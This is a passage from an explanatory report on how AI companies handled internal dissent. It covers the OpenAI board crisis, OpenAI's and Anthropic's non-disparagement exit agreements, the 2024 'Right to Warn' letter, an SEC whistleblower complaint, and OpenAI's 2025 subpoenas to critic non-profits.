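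In Toner's defence, her job was to study AI policy, and a paper on how AI companies signal caution could hardly leave out the company that had released ChatGPT. If directors who do research may only praise their own organisation, readers have no reason to believe the praise. Loyalty to a non-profit's mission can also require a director to say that the organisation is straying from it. A reasonable compromise would have been for Toner to warn the board before publication and leave the passages on OpenAI and Anthropic to her co-authors, with a note explaining why. Readers could then have judged the comparison without wondering whether it was a director's verdict on her own company.

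### The paper's part in Altman's dismissal

The board announced on 17 November 2023 that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work. It did not mention the paper and gave no examples.

According to the directors' later accounts, the decision originated well before October. Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for "at least a year" but had not thought it feasible while most of the board was friendly with Altman. At the request of one or more of the independent directors, he wrote a 52-page memo, which he began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. He admitted that much of the memo rested on what Murati had told him and that he had not checked it with several of the people named. Toner testified that the process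 began when Sutskever approached her and that the directors acted on a "pattern of behavior", not on any single event.

Former directors and later reporting have described several parts of that pattern:

- The board received no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time and a witness for Musk, testified that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about this.
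- Altman did not tell the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, an investment fund bearing the company's name, according to Toner's 2024 interview. OpenAI has called his ownership a temporary arrangement.
- Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, gives this example.

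Toner included the aftermath of the paper among her examples in 2024, but said the press had "way overplayed" it. She said Altman tried to push her out in late October, when the directors were already seriously discussing his dismissal, and that this further damaged their trust in him. On this evidence, Altman's reaction to the paper was one of several reasons for the dismissal, but the paper itself was not. Toner and McCauley had an interest in showing that they had not acted out of resentment over an article. Sutskever's testimony is better evidence that the paper and the dismissal were separate questions, because he disliked the article and still wanted Altman removed.

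Whether the quarrel affected the timing is conjecture. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom Willison (2023) quoted on his blog during the crisis, argued that Altman had used "an inoffensive page in a paper no one read" as a pretext for gaining control of the board. This is possible given the number of votes involved. Dismissing Altman required four votes from the six directors, and exactly four voted for it. Without Toner, Altman and his ally Greg Brockman would have needed only one more vote for a majority of five, and could then have chosen new members. But this doesn't show that Altman had that motive, and Sutskever's reaction shows that someone could object to the paper without any such plan. It is also a guess that the directors hurried because they feared losing a vote. Sutskever did call the process "rushed", but he attributed that to the board's inexperience.

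### The review and what followed

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the decision last. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless he returned and the board resigned. Under the agreement that brought him back, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Adam D'Angelo, who had also voted for the dismissal, stayed on. Toner kept her post at Georgetown.

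The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, but not the full report. The firm found that the previous directors had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that they had acted within their discretion, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to answer their concerns.

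This fits the former directors' accounts better than it first appears. They complained that they could not rely on what Altman told them, including about safety procedures, not that a particular product was dangerous. When Toner repeated the complaint in her 2024 interview, OpenAI's new chairman, Bret Taylor, cited the review and said he was disappointed that she kept returning to the matter. Without the full report, outsiders cannot check how the investigators weighed her claim that Altman had lied in order to remove her. Zilis testified that her greatest concern about the affair was the failure to tell the public what had really happened.

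The Musk trial did not settle the point either. Musk's claims were about OpenAI's turn from charity to business, and the judge dismissed them after an advisory jury sided with the company, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported. OpenAI had already announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors to report concerns, along with the review's findings, in March 2024. It did not announce any rule on what directors may publish about the company.

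## OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 open letter on the right to warn

On 17 May 2024, two months after OpenAI announced its hotline for employees' concerns, Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported that people who left the company had to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing equity they had already earned. In a passage that Willison quoted on his blog, she wrote that the ban lasted "for the rest of their lives" and that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. Five days later Vox published a second article, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents.

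### How the exit papers worked

When employees left, OpenAI sent them a separation letter and a general release, a contract in which they would give up legal claims against the company. Many employers offer extra severance pay in return for such a release. OpenAI instead told departing employees to sign within 60 days "in order to retain" their vested units, the company's equivalent of shares, which they had already earned.

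The release also contained several promises about speech. The forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quoted the main ones:

- The signer agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party in a way calculated to harm its reputation. A company can already sue over damaging falsehoods, so the important words were "disparaging" and "derogatory", which can also cover the truth. The promise had no end date.
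- The signer would "now and forever" keep the terms of the agreement confidential. The ban on criticism was one of those terms, so a former employee could not explain why he or she had nothing to say.
- Anyone who broke these promises would be liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", without an upper limit.

The letter allowed 60 days to sign, but in two cases that Vox examined, the documents expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week, OpenAI refused. A representative told another that not signing "could impact your equity". Most people gave in and signed.

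One departing employee declined to sign the first set of papers and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him a second set with a different threat. If he did not sign, he could not take part in future tender offers, in which an unlisted company arranges for investors to buy shares from its staff. He could have kept his units without ever being able to turn them into cash.

OpenAI's authority for both threats came from the incorporation documents of the holding company that managed its equity. Under these documents, departing employees lost their vested units if they did not sign a release within 60 days. OpenAI could also reduce a dismissed employee's vested holding to zero and decide who could sell in a tender offer. CNBC (2024) reported that in at least two earlier tender offers, former employees could sell no more than $2 million each, compared with $10 million for current employees.

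Suppose an engineer leaves with $200,000 in savings and vested units worth $1.8 million on paper. If she signs the exit agreement, she keeps all $2 million and can sell every unit at the next tender offer. If she refuses and OpenAI cancels the units, she has only her savings. If OpenAI instead bars her from selling, she keeps the units but can spend only her savings, perhaps for years. Even if she puts the chance of either outcome at one in ten, refusing costs her $180,000 on average. In return, she keeps the right to make criticisms she may not have thought of yet. If she refused an ordinary severance offer of $30,000, she would lose only that money and keep her units.

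Signing carries a risk too. If she later published a critical article and OpenAI proved that the article had lost it a $5 million contract, she would owe damages of two and a half times everything she owned. A court might well refuse to enforce such a term. Beth Barnes, who signed when she left OpenAI and later became head of research at METR, replied to the forum post that, according to recent legal advice, the agreement was probably unenforceable. But an engineer with seven days to decide would have struggled to find that out.

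Hilton signed to keep his equity, whereas Barnes said she was "pretty sure" it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take hers. She had assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism.

### Two departures in spring 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it tried to build AI smarter than people. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger Zvi, reproduces his public statement and parts of a New York Times report. According to the Times, Kokotajlo had urged Altman the year before to "pivot to safety"; Altman claimed to agree, but little changed.

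Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit papers and told OpenAI he thought the policy was unethical. The company accepted his decision. He expected to lose his vested equity after 60 days, and estimated that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. Refusing left him free to criticise OpenAI, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still barred him from revealing what he had seen there.

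Jan Leike resigned in the week of Vox's first report. He and Sutskever had led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than humans. On 17 May Leike wrote that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as NBC Los Angeles (2024) reported. He also said that the company had left his team short of resources and was neglecting the safety problems of its next generation of models. OpenAI disbanded the team that week and reassigned some of its members. Altman replied that he was sorry Leike was leaving and conceded that OpenAI had more to do.

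Part of this dispute concerned OpenAI's promise, made when it announced the team, to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to the problem of controlling superhuman AI. After senators asked about the promise in July 2024, OpenAI answered that it had always meant safety work across the company, not just one team. It had written in 2023 that many teams would contribute. But "safety work" is much broader than the problem OpenAI had named, and without figures for who received the computing power, outsiders cannot tell whether it kept the promise.

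### What Altman knew

The day after Vox's first report, Altman apologised on social media. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign: "vested equity is vested equity, full stop." He said of the provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019, that "the team" had noticed it about a month earlier, and that he was to blame for the delay.

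Vox then published documents signed by executives. Kwon and the head of human resources had signed a separation letter containing the 60-day threat. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release. Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation documents on 10 April 2023. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into those documents without Altman's knowledge. Kwon apologised for the distress caused to former staff but did not answer the question.

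Gizmodo took the leaked documents as a sign that Altman did know. His signature alone is weaker evidence, because chief executives sign long legal documents they have not read closely. If he was telling the truth, though, nobody had told him about a very unusual term. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Kwon is harder to excuse, since the letter he signed stated the threat in one plain sentence.

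Altman said that OpenAI never cancelled anyone's vested equity, and no former employee has publicly contradicted him. If the threat of cancellation was enough to make people sign the exit agreements, OpenAI would not have needed to carry it out.

### The release of former staff

On 23 May OpenAI sent former employees a memo promising not to cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, a promise that covered Kokotajlo. The company also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former staff from existing ones, unless OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them.

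The emails that carried out this promise varied in wording. In one, OpenAI said it was "releasing" the recipient from the clause. In another, it said only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, so it could still change its mind. Barnes pointed out that under the original terms any change needed both parties' signatures, so the legal effect of an informal email was unclear.

One former employee wanted to announce being released, but the email had lifted only the ban on criticism, not the duty to keep that ban secret. The person had to ask human resources for permission to mention the clause at all. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that over 500 people might have signed such agreements and found only five who had publicly reported their release. Some of the others may have received the email and kept quiet for the same reason. The list included people who had moved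 into AI policy or safety testing, some of them for governments, so the public had an interest in knowing whether they could criticise OpenAI.

The memo also left open whether OpenAI could still stop critics from selling their shares. In June the company told staff that current and former employees could take part in tender offers on equal terms, a change that Fortune (2024) linked to criticism of earlier sales. According to CNBC, OpenAI also withdrew a provision that some feared would let it force anyone to sell back their shares. In a July letter, five U.S. senators asked OpenAI to commit to not using such restrictions against employees who raised concerns. OpenAI repeated that it would not cancel vested equity, which did not address their request. It also pledged not to enforce non-disparagement agreements except in specific cases, NDTV reported.

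### The right to warn letter

Kokotajlo and some other former OpenAI employees wanted the whole industry to make broader commitments. On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that, without effective government oversight, insiders were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help enough, they wrote, because these focus on illegal acts and many of the risks of AI were not yet regulated. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

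1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other earned benefits.
2. It will set up a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let employees raise these concerns publicly as well, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
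4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Seven people signed the letter by name and six signed anonymously. Eleven came from OpenAI: five named former employees, two anonymous former employees and four anonymous current employees. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously worked at Anthropic. Nanda was the only signatory to criticise the industry under his own name while still employed in it. He said he had nothing in particular to warn about and had signed partly to show that the letter was not only about OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

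An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Google declined to comment.

Journalists who hoped for revelations got few. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo had made only one specific allegation in the accompanying Times article. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges seemed so thin, but readers could not tell whether a signatory was withholding evidence or had none.

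### Objections to going public

The fourth principle drew the most criticism, because it would protect people who broke a confidentiality agreement. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, agreed that the field needed some protection for whistleblowers but called this principle "obviously crazy". He argued that confidential information from a frontier developer could be dangerous in the wrong hands, and that the principle would let safety staff reveal it "at will, based on their own judgement". He would have preferred a narrower right to discuss risks without revealing confidential material.

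Achiam also feared for the relationship between safety staff and their employers. He believed company leaders had long let employees talk openly about AI causing a catastrophe, on the one condition that they kept company secrets. If managers came to see safety researchers as likely leakers, they might stop sharing information with them, and the researchers would know less about the risks they were supposed to catch. Zvi doubted that employees were as free as Achiam claimed, but agreed that the fourth principle was "asking a lot".

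The signatories had anticipated some of this. They accepted that employees should not reveal confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should try it first. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, a signatory who had left OpenAI, distinguished trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions, which might give a competitor no advantage. For instance, an employee could reveal that managers had cut a safety test short without explaining how the model worked.

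This answers the worry about trade secrets better than the worry about judgement. The signatories did not say who would decide whether a process was inadequate or had failed. Until an adequate one existed, they wanted employees to remain free to go straight to the public. An employee could have argued that OpenAI's new hotline did not count because it did not reach regulators or an independent organisation, and OpenAI would surely have disagreed. An outside body with the power to settle such disputes would have made the principle easier to accept.

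Zvi's best example of why internal routes may not be enough was Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed earlier in 2024. Aschenbrenner said he had sent the board a memo about weak protection against foreign spies, received a formal warning for it, and later heard from the company that the memo was why it dismissed him rather than warning him again. OpenAI's stated reason was that he had leaked a planning document to outside researchers, though he said he had removed the confidential parts first. He too declined to sign the exit papers, giving up equity worth close to $1 million. This is mainly his own account, but if it is accurate, even a report to the company's directors could count against an employee.

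### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

One or more anonymous whistleblowers instead argued that OpenAI's contracts were already illegal. In June 2024 they filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. An SEC rule forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible breach of securities law to the agency. The whistleblowers' law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, summarised the alleged violations in *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). The firm said that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. It said the agreements also required staff to keep unlawful terms secret and to give up the financial rewards that Congress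 had created for whistleblowers.

They wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing a non-disclosure agreement, make the company tell current and former staff about their rights, and fine it for each improper agreement. Senator Chuck Grassley, whose office gave the press their letter to the SEC's chair, said OpenAI's practices appeared to have a "chilling effect". On 1 August, in a letter to Altman, Grassley (2024) asked for copies of the revised agreements and a list of any SEC investigations since 2023.

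The SEC responded to the complaint, according to the whistleblowers' lawyer, but The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. No penalty against OpenAI over the agreements appears to have become public since. The legal theory was still reasonable. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) reported that the SEC fined the shoe retailer Foot Locker under the same rule that month because its separation agreements made former staff give up whistleblower awards.

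Even a victory would have only partly helped safety staff, because the rule protects reports about securities law, such as a claim that a company misled its investors. An employee who thinks a model is dangerous but believes nobody has lied to investors about it would need some other protection, such as a newer statute or OpenAI's later policy on raising concerns.

### Anthropic's severance terms

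Anthropic had also used secret non-disparagement clauses. In July 2024, after a discussion began on the forum LessWrong, Nanda confirmed that he had signed one in return for a cash payment when he left the company in mid-2022, after six months. He had no equity to lose, and Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer to advise him. The clause was mutual and allowed him to make protected disclosures under British law and to report crimes or regulatory breaches. Even so, he wrote, he had undervalued his freedom to speak and had not seriously considered turning down the money.

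One of Anthropic's co-founders had already written on the forum that the company had never tied such clauses to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had decided that this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the clauses since 1 June, about two weeks after Vox's first report on OpenAI. He added that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clauses against people who raised safety concerns.

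He also said he regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could mention the clause. Other forum users objected to that word, and Nanda's contract supports their objection because it required both sides to keep the "terms and existence of this agreement" confidential. The company then said it did not deny having used confidential clauses, and that signers could now mention them regardless. Its promise not to enforce the clause covered only safety concerns, but it released Nanda from the clause entirely when he asked.

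Anthropic's terms were much less coercive than OpenAI's, since someone who refused them lost a payment rather than years of earned income. The secrecy had the same effect on the public. Once free to speak, Nanda said he was broadly a fan of Anthropic but worried that it was adding to the race for more capable models.

### What former staff have said since

Former OpenAI employees have criticised the company openly since 2024. That August, Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that nearly half the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of highly capable AI had left within several months. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked the judge in Musk's lawsuit to accept a "friend of the court" brief, a submission from people who are not parties to a case, in which they accused OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit roots (Fortune, 2025). Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig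 filed the request for them.

One of the twelve, Todor Markov, added a declaration about the exit agreements. He called Altman "a person of low integrity" and said Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew of the agreements. Markov had by then joined Anthropic, a direct competitor, and his accusation does not settle what Altman knew in 2023, but the old clause forbade statements like this. In July 2026 another former researcher told Fortune's *‘I’m just stuck’* (2026) that his $700,000 of OpenAI equity was overvalued, a claim the company is also unlikely to welcome.

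As of 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have restored non-disparagement clauses to its standard exit agreements. Both made exceptions for mutual agreements in 2024, so some former staff may still be bound by one. The public would not know if the terms were secret, which also makes it harder to establish whether other frontier developers use such clauses.

Barnes doubted that these clauses had ever been the main obstacle, since confidentiality agreements already kept staff from criticising anything they had seen on the job. She thought researchers also held back because a company could become less willing to work with them or make life harder for their friends still working there, and because they wanted outsiders to see them as neutral experts. OpenAI's May 2024 memo did not remove the confidentiality agreements or these other reasons for holding back.

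## Employees posting under their own names, 2025 to 2026

Some employees criticise AI companies in public while still working at one, usually on X. The usual understanding is that they may post their opinions if they speak for themselves and reveal no secrets. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, put part of this in writing in an October 2025 post, which Zvi reproduced in *OpenAI #15*. Kwon wrote that staff were "free to express their takes on regulation" even if they disagreed with the company. As an example, he said that during the 2024 debate over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, OpenAI had told employees they could sign a petition supporting it.

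### A ranking that mentioned Grok 3

On 8 February 2025 Benjamin De Kraker, who worked on xAI's human data team, posted a ranking of AI models for writing code and labelled it "my opinion". He put three OpenAI models roughly level at the top, followed by "Grok 3 (expected, tbd)", which xAI had not yet released, and then models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and others. Four days later he announced that he had resigned. In a message quoted in Windows Central's *Elon Musk says it's "weird" that an xAI engineer was forced to resign* (2025), he wrote that xAI had told him to delete the post or be fired, and that he had decided to keep it up.

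De Kraker said xAI's official demand described even the words "Grok 3 – TBD" as confidential information. He called this absurd, because xAI had mentioned the model in a blog post and its head, Elon Musk, had talked about it repeatedly. He suspected the company was annoyed because he had not guessed that Grok 3 would rank first, though he said he didn't know how good it would be. He also declined to describe a feature he had been working on, because that would be "actual" confidential information.

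xAI is not known to have given its own account. Musk replied to the resignation post with two words, "That's weird", and Al-Sibai, in *Elon Musk’s AI Company Just Sacked an Engineer for Posting*, found no sign that he had done anything further. His reply suggests that the demand came from someone below him.

If De Kraker described the demand accurately, xAI gave a poor reason for it, because a company can hardly keep secret a product that its chief executive is advertising. A better argument would have been that readers knew where De Kraker worked and might have taken an "expected" place behind OpenAI's models as a hint about unpublished test results. Labelling the ranking as an opinion would not have prevented this, because the label did not tell readers what the opinion was based on. Even so, xAI could have asked him to take Grok 3 off the list without threatening his job.

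### Opinions and disclosures

OpenAI's written rules also treat opinions and disclosures differently. Its 2026 statement on political advocacy lets staff take part in politics on their own behalf, but its policy on raising concerns lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as a violation, along with theft and bribery. An employee who gives a journalist their opinion of a published safety report is therefore in a much stronger position than one who hands over the draft.

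It is less clear how OpenAI would treat an employee who used only public facts to criticise its conduct. Kwon's assurance was about regulation, so an employee could reasonably read it as covering a post in favour of a bill the company dislikes, but not necessarily a post about whether a new model is safe or how the company behaves in court.

Section 980 of California's Labor Code gives staff some privacy by forbidding employers to request access to their personal social media accounts. When The New York Times, which was suing OpenAI, asked for messages that OpenAI staff had sent on X, the company cited this law to argue that it had no control over them. According to SDNY Blog, which follows the federal courts in Manhattan, the judge still ordered the production of direct messages from the defendants' employees. Staff who write privately to a journalist or a former colleague therefore cannot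 be sure that their messages will stay private if someone sues their employer. The law also does little for someone in De Kraker's position, because an employer can read a public post without requesting access to the account.

### Criticism of a rival

In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without publishing a system card on the model's risks. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, publicly criticised the omission. Futurism reported that he named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek as developers that do publish such information. He joked that even DeepSeek's R1 model "at least sometimes requires jailbreak", meaning that users sometimes had to trick it into producing harmful material. He also objected to Grok's AI companions, which he thought amplified the worst problems of emotional dependence on chatbots.

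Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless" and a break with the industry's best practices, as Fortune (2025) reported.

Barak and Marks risked much less at work than an xAI employee would have for the same criticism. An employer has little reason to punish criticism of a competitor, and may gain customers from it. Readers therefore have some reason to suspect the motive, but how much that matters depends on the claim. Anyone could check whether xAI had published a system card, so it made no difference who pointed out that it was missing. Calling the omission "reckless" is a judgement of its seriousness, and a reader might wonder whether Marks would have judged Anthropic as severely.

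Marks partly answered this by writing that "Anthropic, OpenAI, and Google's release practices have issues" too, but that these companies at least did something to assess safety before release and documented the results. One such issue was that Google had taken months to publish a safety report on its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. That summer the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, found that no major AI company was dealing adequately with the risks of advanced models, although OpenAI and Anthropic had become more transparent. This supports Marks's comparison, but it reflects less well on his employer than readers of the posts about xAI might have assumed.

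Criticism of one's own employer usually carries more weight because the speaker has something to lose. Courts similarly treat statements as more credible when they damage the person who made them. Criticism of the whole industry is harder to classify because it includes the employer without singling it out, and a company that advertises its caution may even welcome it.

If staff feel safe criticising only their competitors, their posts can mislead readers even when every post is true. Suppose two companies each release three models without a safety report, but one has fifty researchers who post regularly and the other has five. Readers will hear far more about the second company's failures.

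Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, says he made similar criticisms inside the company. In a lawsuit described in Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), he claims he repeatedly told his supervisors that xAI was not prioritizing safety as it developed Grok. He says xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present to its leaders on the subject. If his allegations are true, he lost his job for raising internally the kind of concerns that researchers at two competitors had been free to post publicly.

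### The subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy interrupted Nathan Calvin's dinner to serve him with a subpoena from OpenAI. Calvin was general counsel of Encode, a non-profit with three full-time employees that had worked on SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblower protection at AI companies. Encode had also filed a brief supporting some of Elon Musk's arguments in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Calvin waited until the governor had signed the bill, then wrote on X on 10 October that OpenAI had used the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, reported his accusation and the argument it started. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode, and that OpenAI had demanded his private messages about SB 53, including those to legislators and former OpenAI employees.

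Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, shared Calvin's thread the same day and commented that "this doesn't seem great". He said he was possibly risking his whole career and that the views were all his own. Achiam accepted that Musk was "out to get us", but thought OpenAI could fight him with what was already public. He wrote that the company must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". In his view, dangerous misuse of power comes from many small, borderline choices that nobody challenges, and he meant his thread to challenge one of them.

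Achiam compared the episode with the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, which he called the company's most significant crisis so far. He praised Daniel Kokotajlo as "genuinely heroic" for his role in that dispute, although he had objected to the part about confidential information in the open letter that Kokotajlo signed. OpenAI could not plausibly have accused Achiam of a leak, because he commented on facts that Calvin had already published and revealed nothing confidential.

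Kwon defended the subpoenas in two posts. When Fortune asked for comment, OpenAI referred it to the first post, which in effect made that post an official statement. Kwon wrote that Encode had been among the first outside groups to support Musk in court and had not fully disclosed its funding. He argued that it was surprising for a safety organisation to side with Musk, and said OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. He called subpoenas a routine step. He added that deputies often serve legal papers part-time, and that the deputy in this case had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

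Kwon also published the nine requests for documents. Most concerned links to Musk, Meta or the Future of Life Institute, or Musk's attempt to buy OpenAI. Three went further and asked for:

- the name of every person or organisation that had funded Encode, with amounts and dates;
- all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure, and any change to it;
- all documents and communications about SB 53 or its possible effect on OpenAI.

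When readers pointed out the last of these, Kwon replied that "all" is standard language, which the two sides' lawyers then narrow by negotiation.

Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later campaigned against its restructuring, gave the most detailed reply. He accepted that OpenAI was entitled to some information, because it had filed its own claims accusing Musk of harassment. But he wrote that such requests have to be narrow and well-founded, and that companies very rarely subpoena a non-profit for filing a brief. Encode's brief had already included information on its funding. At least three other groups that received subpoenas had filed no brief in the case, but they had all campaigned against OpenAI's plan to change its structure.

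Kwon had a fair point that Musk's money could have been relevant, but OpenAI could have asked about it without requesting every document on a state bill. In his point about negotiation, he also overlooked the cost of negotiating. Encode's lawyers worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). Tyler Johnston, the only employee of a watchdog group, the Midas Project, received similar demands. Afterwards, every insurer he approached refused him legal cover, at least one explicitly because of the dispute. The journalist Timothy Lee suggested that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. This is possible, but Kwon then defended their actions.

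The two sides also disagreed about OpenAI's position on the bill. Kwon said that the company "did not oppose SB53" and had only commented on how it should fit with other standards. In a letter to the governor, OpenAI had asked California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a US federal agency or joined a framework such as the European Union's code of practice. Calvin argued that this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from the bill's main requirements.

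The subpoenas also affected people who had worked at OpenAI. The Midas Project had helped produce The OpenAI Files, a 50-page report on the company that drew on confidential conversations with former employees. If Johnston had handed over everything OpenAI asked for, the company could have learned who had talked to him. A former employee who hears of such a demand has a reason to stay away from outside critics, even if OpenAI only wanted to find out about Musk.

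#### What became of the subpoenas and of Achiam

OpenAI got little from the requests. In late August, before Calvin's thread, a federal magistrate judge blocked further inquiries into Musk's $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI and any part Meta had played in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). Field quoted a judge who had doubts after "having seen the scope" of OpenAI's requests. Encode refused to hand over any documents and said it heard nothing more. Johnston also did not produce everything OpenAI had demanded. Kwon wrote in October that the evidence-gathering stage of the case had closed.

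By then, at least seven non-profits had received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Musk lost the case in May 2026 because he had sued too late. The verdict did not concern whether OpenAI had treated its critics fairly.

Achiam's post does not seem to have changed the company's position. Kwon defended the subpoenas twice in 2025, whereas in 2024 OpenAI had withdrawn its exit terms within about a week of the first press report. One likely reason for the difference is that the exit terms threatened the savings of staff OpenAI needed to keep, while the subpoenas burdened small outside groups. Achiam may still have told his colleagues something new. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, suspected that almost nobody at the company knew what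 its lawyers were doing.

Achiam kept his job at the time. In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded his team and moved its seven employees elsewhere, and he became "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. By August he had left. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed his departure alongside those of the company's head of safety systems and its head of ethics. No public evidence connects either change to his thread. The gap of several months and the other departures make simple punishment a less likely explanation, but an outsider could not rule it out.

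Some people took Achiam's fear for his career as a bad sign about OpenAI. Zvi disagreed, because he thought companies could reasonably expect staff not to air internal problems without permission. He argued that few employers would let someone in Achiam's position criticise them so strongly without any risk. That is probably true, but if so, more employees are likely to agree with such posts than to write them.

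### Dean Ball and the employer's influence

Dean Ball made unusually explicit arrangements to protect his freedom to post. He had helped write the Trump administration's AI plan and was known for his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He was to join OpenAI on 6 July 2026 to lead a new policy team, reporting to Kwon. In a newsletter post, *That Untravell'd World*, he told readers that nobody at OpenAI would approve or edit his newsletter, X account or forthcoming book, and that he could publicly disagree with the company's leaders. He would not have taken the job without these terms.

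Ball listed some exceptions. He might be unable to comment on lawsuits involving OpenAI, particularly if he had inside knowledge of them, or on future products and other confidential plans. These limits are ordinary, but De Kraker's post mentioned an unreleased product and Achiam's criticised his employer's conduct in a lawsuit. Either post might have been off limits under Ball's terms, depending on how broadly OpenAI's lawyers read the exceptions.

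Later in July, Ball said that posting had become unproductive for him because of hostility to his employer, not because of censorship. This is plausible, since a policy writer who proposes a rule for AI companies will get more replies about OpenAI, and fewer about the rule, if he works there than if he works at a think tank. He may then post less even though nobody has told him to, and the public loses the view of someone who knows how the company works.

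Critics answered that an employer does not need to censor someone whose salary, promotion and access to colleagues depend on its goodwill, because that person can work out which posts would cause trouble. Hiring also affects how much staff disagree with their employer. Ball wrote that he expected no stark disagreements with OpenAI because he already shared many of its objectives, which was partly why he took the job. The Next Web (2026) raised the concern that he had helped write the government's AI plan and then gone to work for a company that stood to benefit from it. It acknowledged that he had often criticised both AI companies and the government, and that OpenAI said it wanted him to "pressure-test" its thinking.

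Readers can allow for the employer's influence by treating an OpenAI employee's praise of OpenAI with some caution and otherwise judging the argument on its merits. This works reasonably well for posts they can see but badly for posts the employee decided not to write, so both complaints still matter.

Suppose an employee forms ten opinions about his employer's decisions in a year, five favourable and five critical, and posts all the favourable ones but only one of the critical ones. Readers who knew that he had posted only one in five of his criticisms could multiply by five to get the right balance. If they guessed instead that he had posted half, they would count two criticisms and conclude that he approved of five decisions in seven. Most readers know which way an employee is likely to lean, but not how many criticisms he has kept to himself. He may not know either, if he stopped thinking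 about some of them before he got as far as writing a post.
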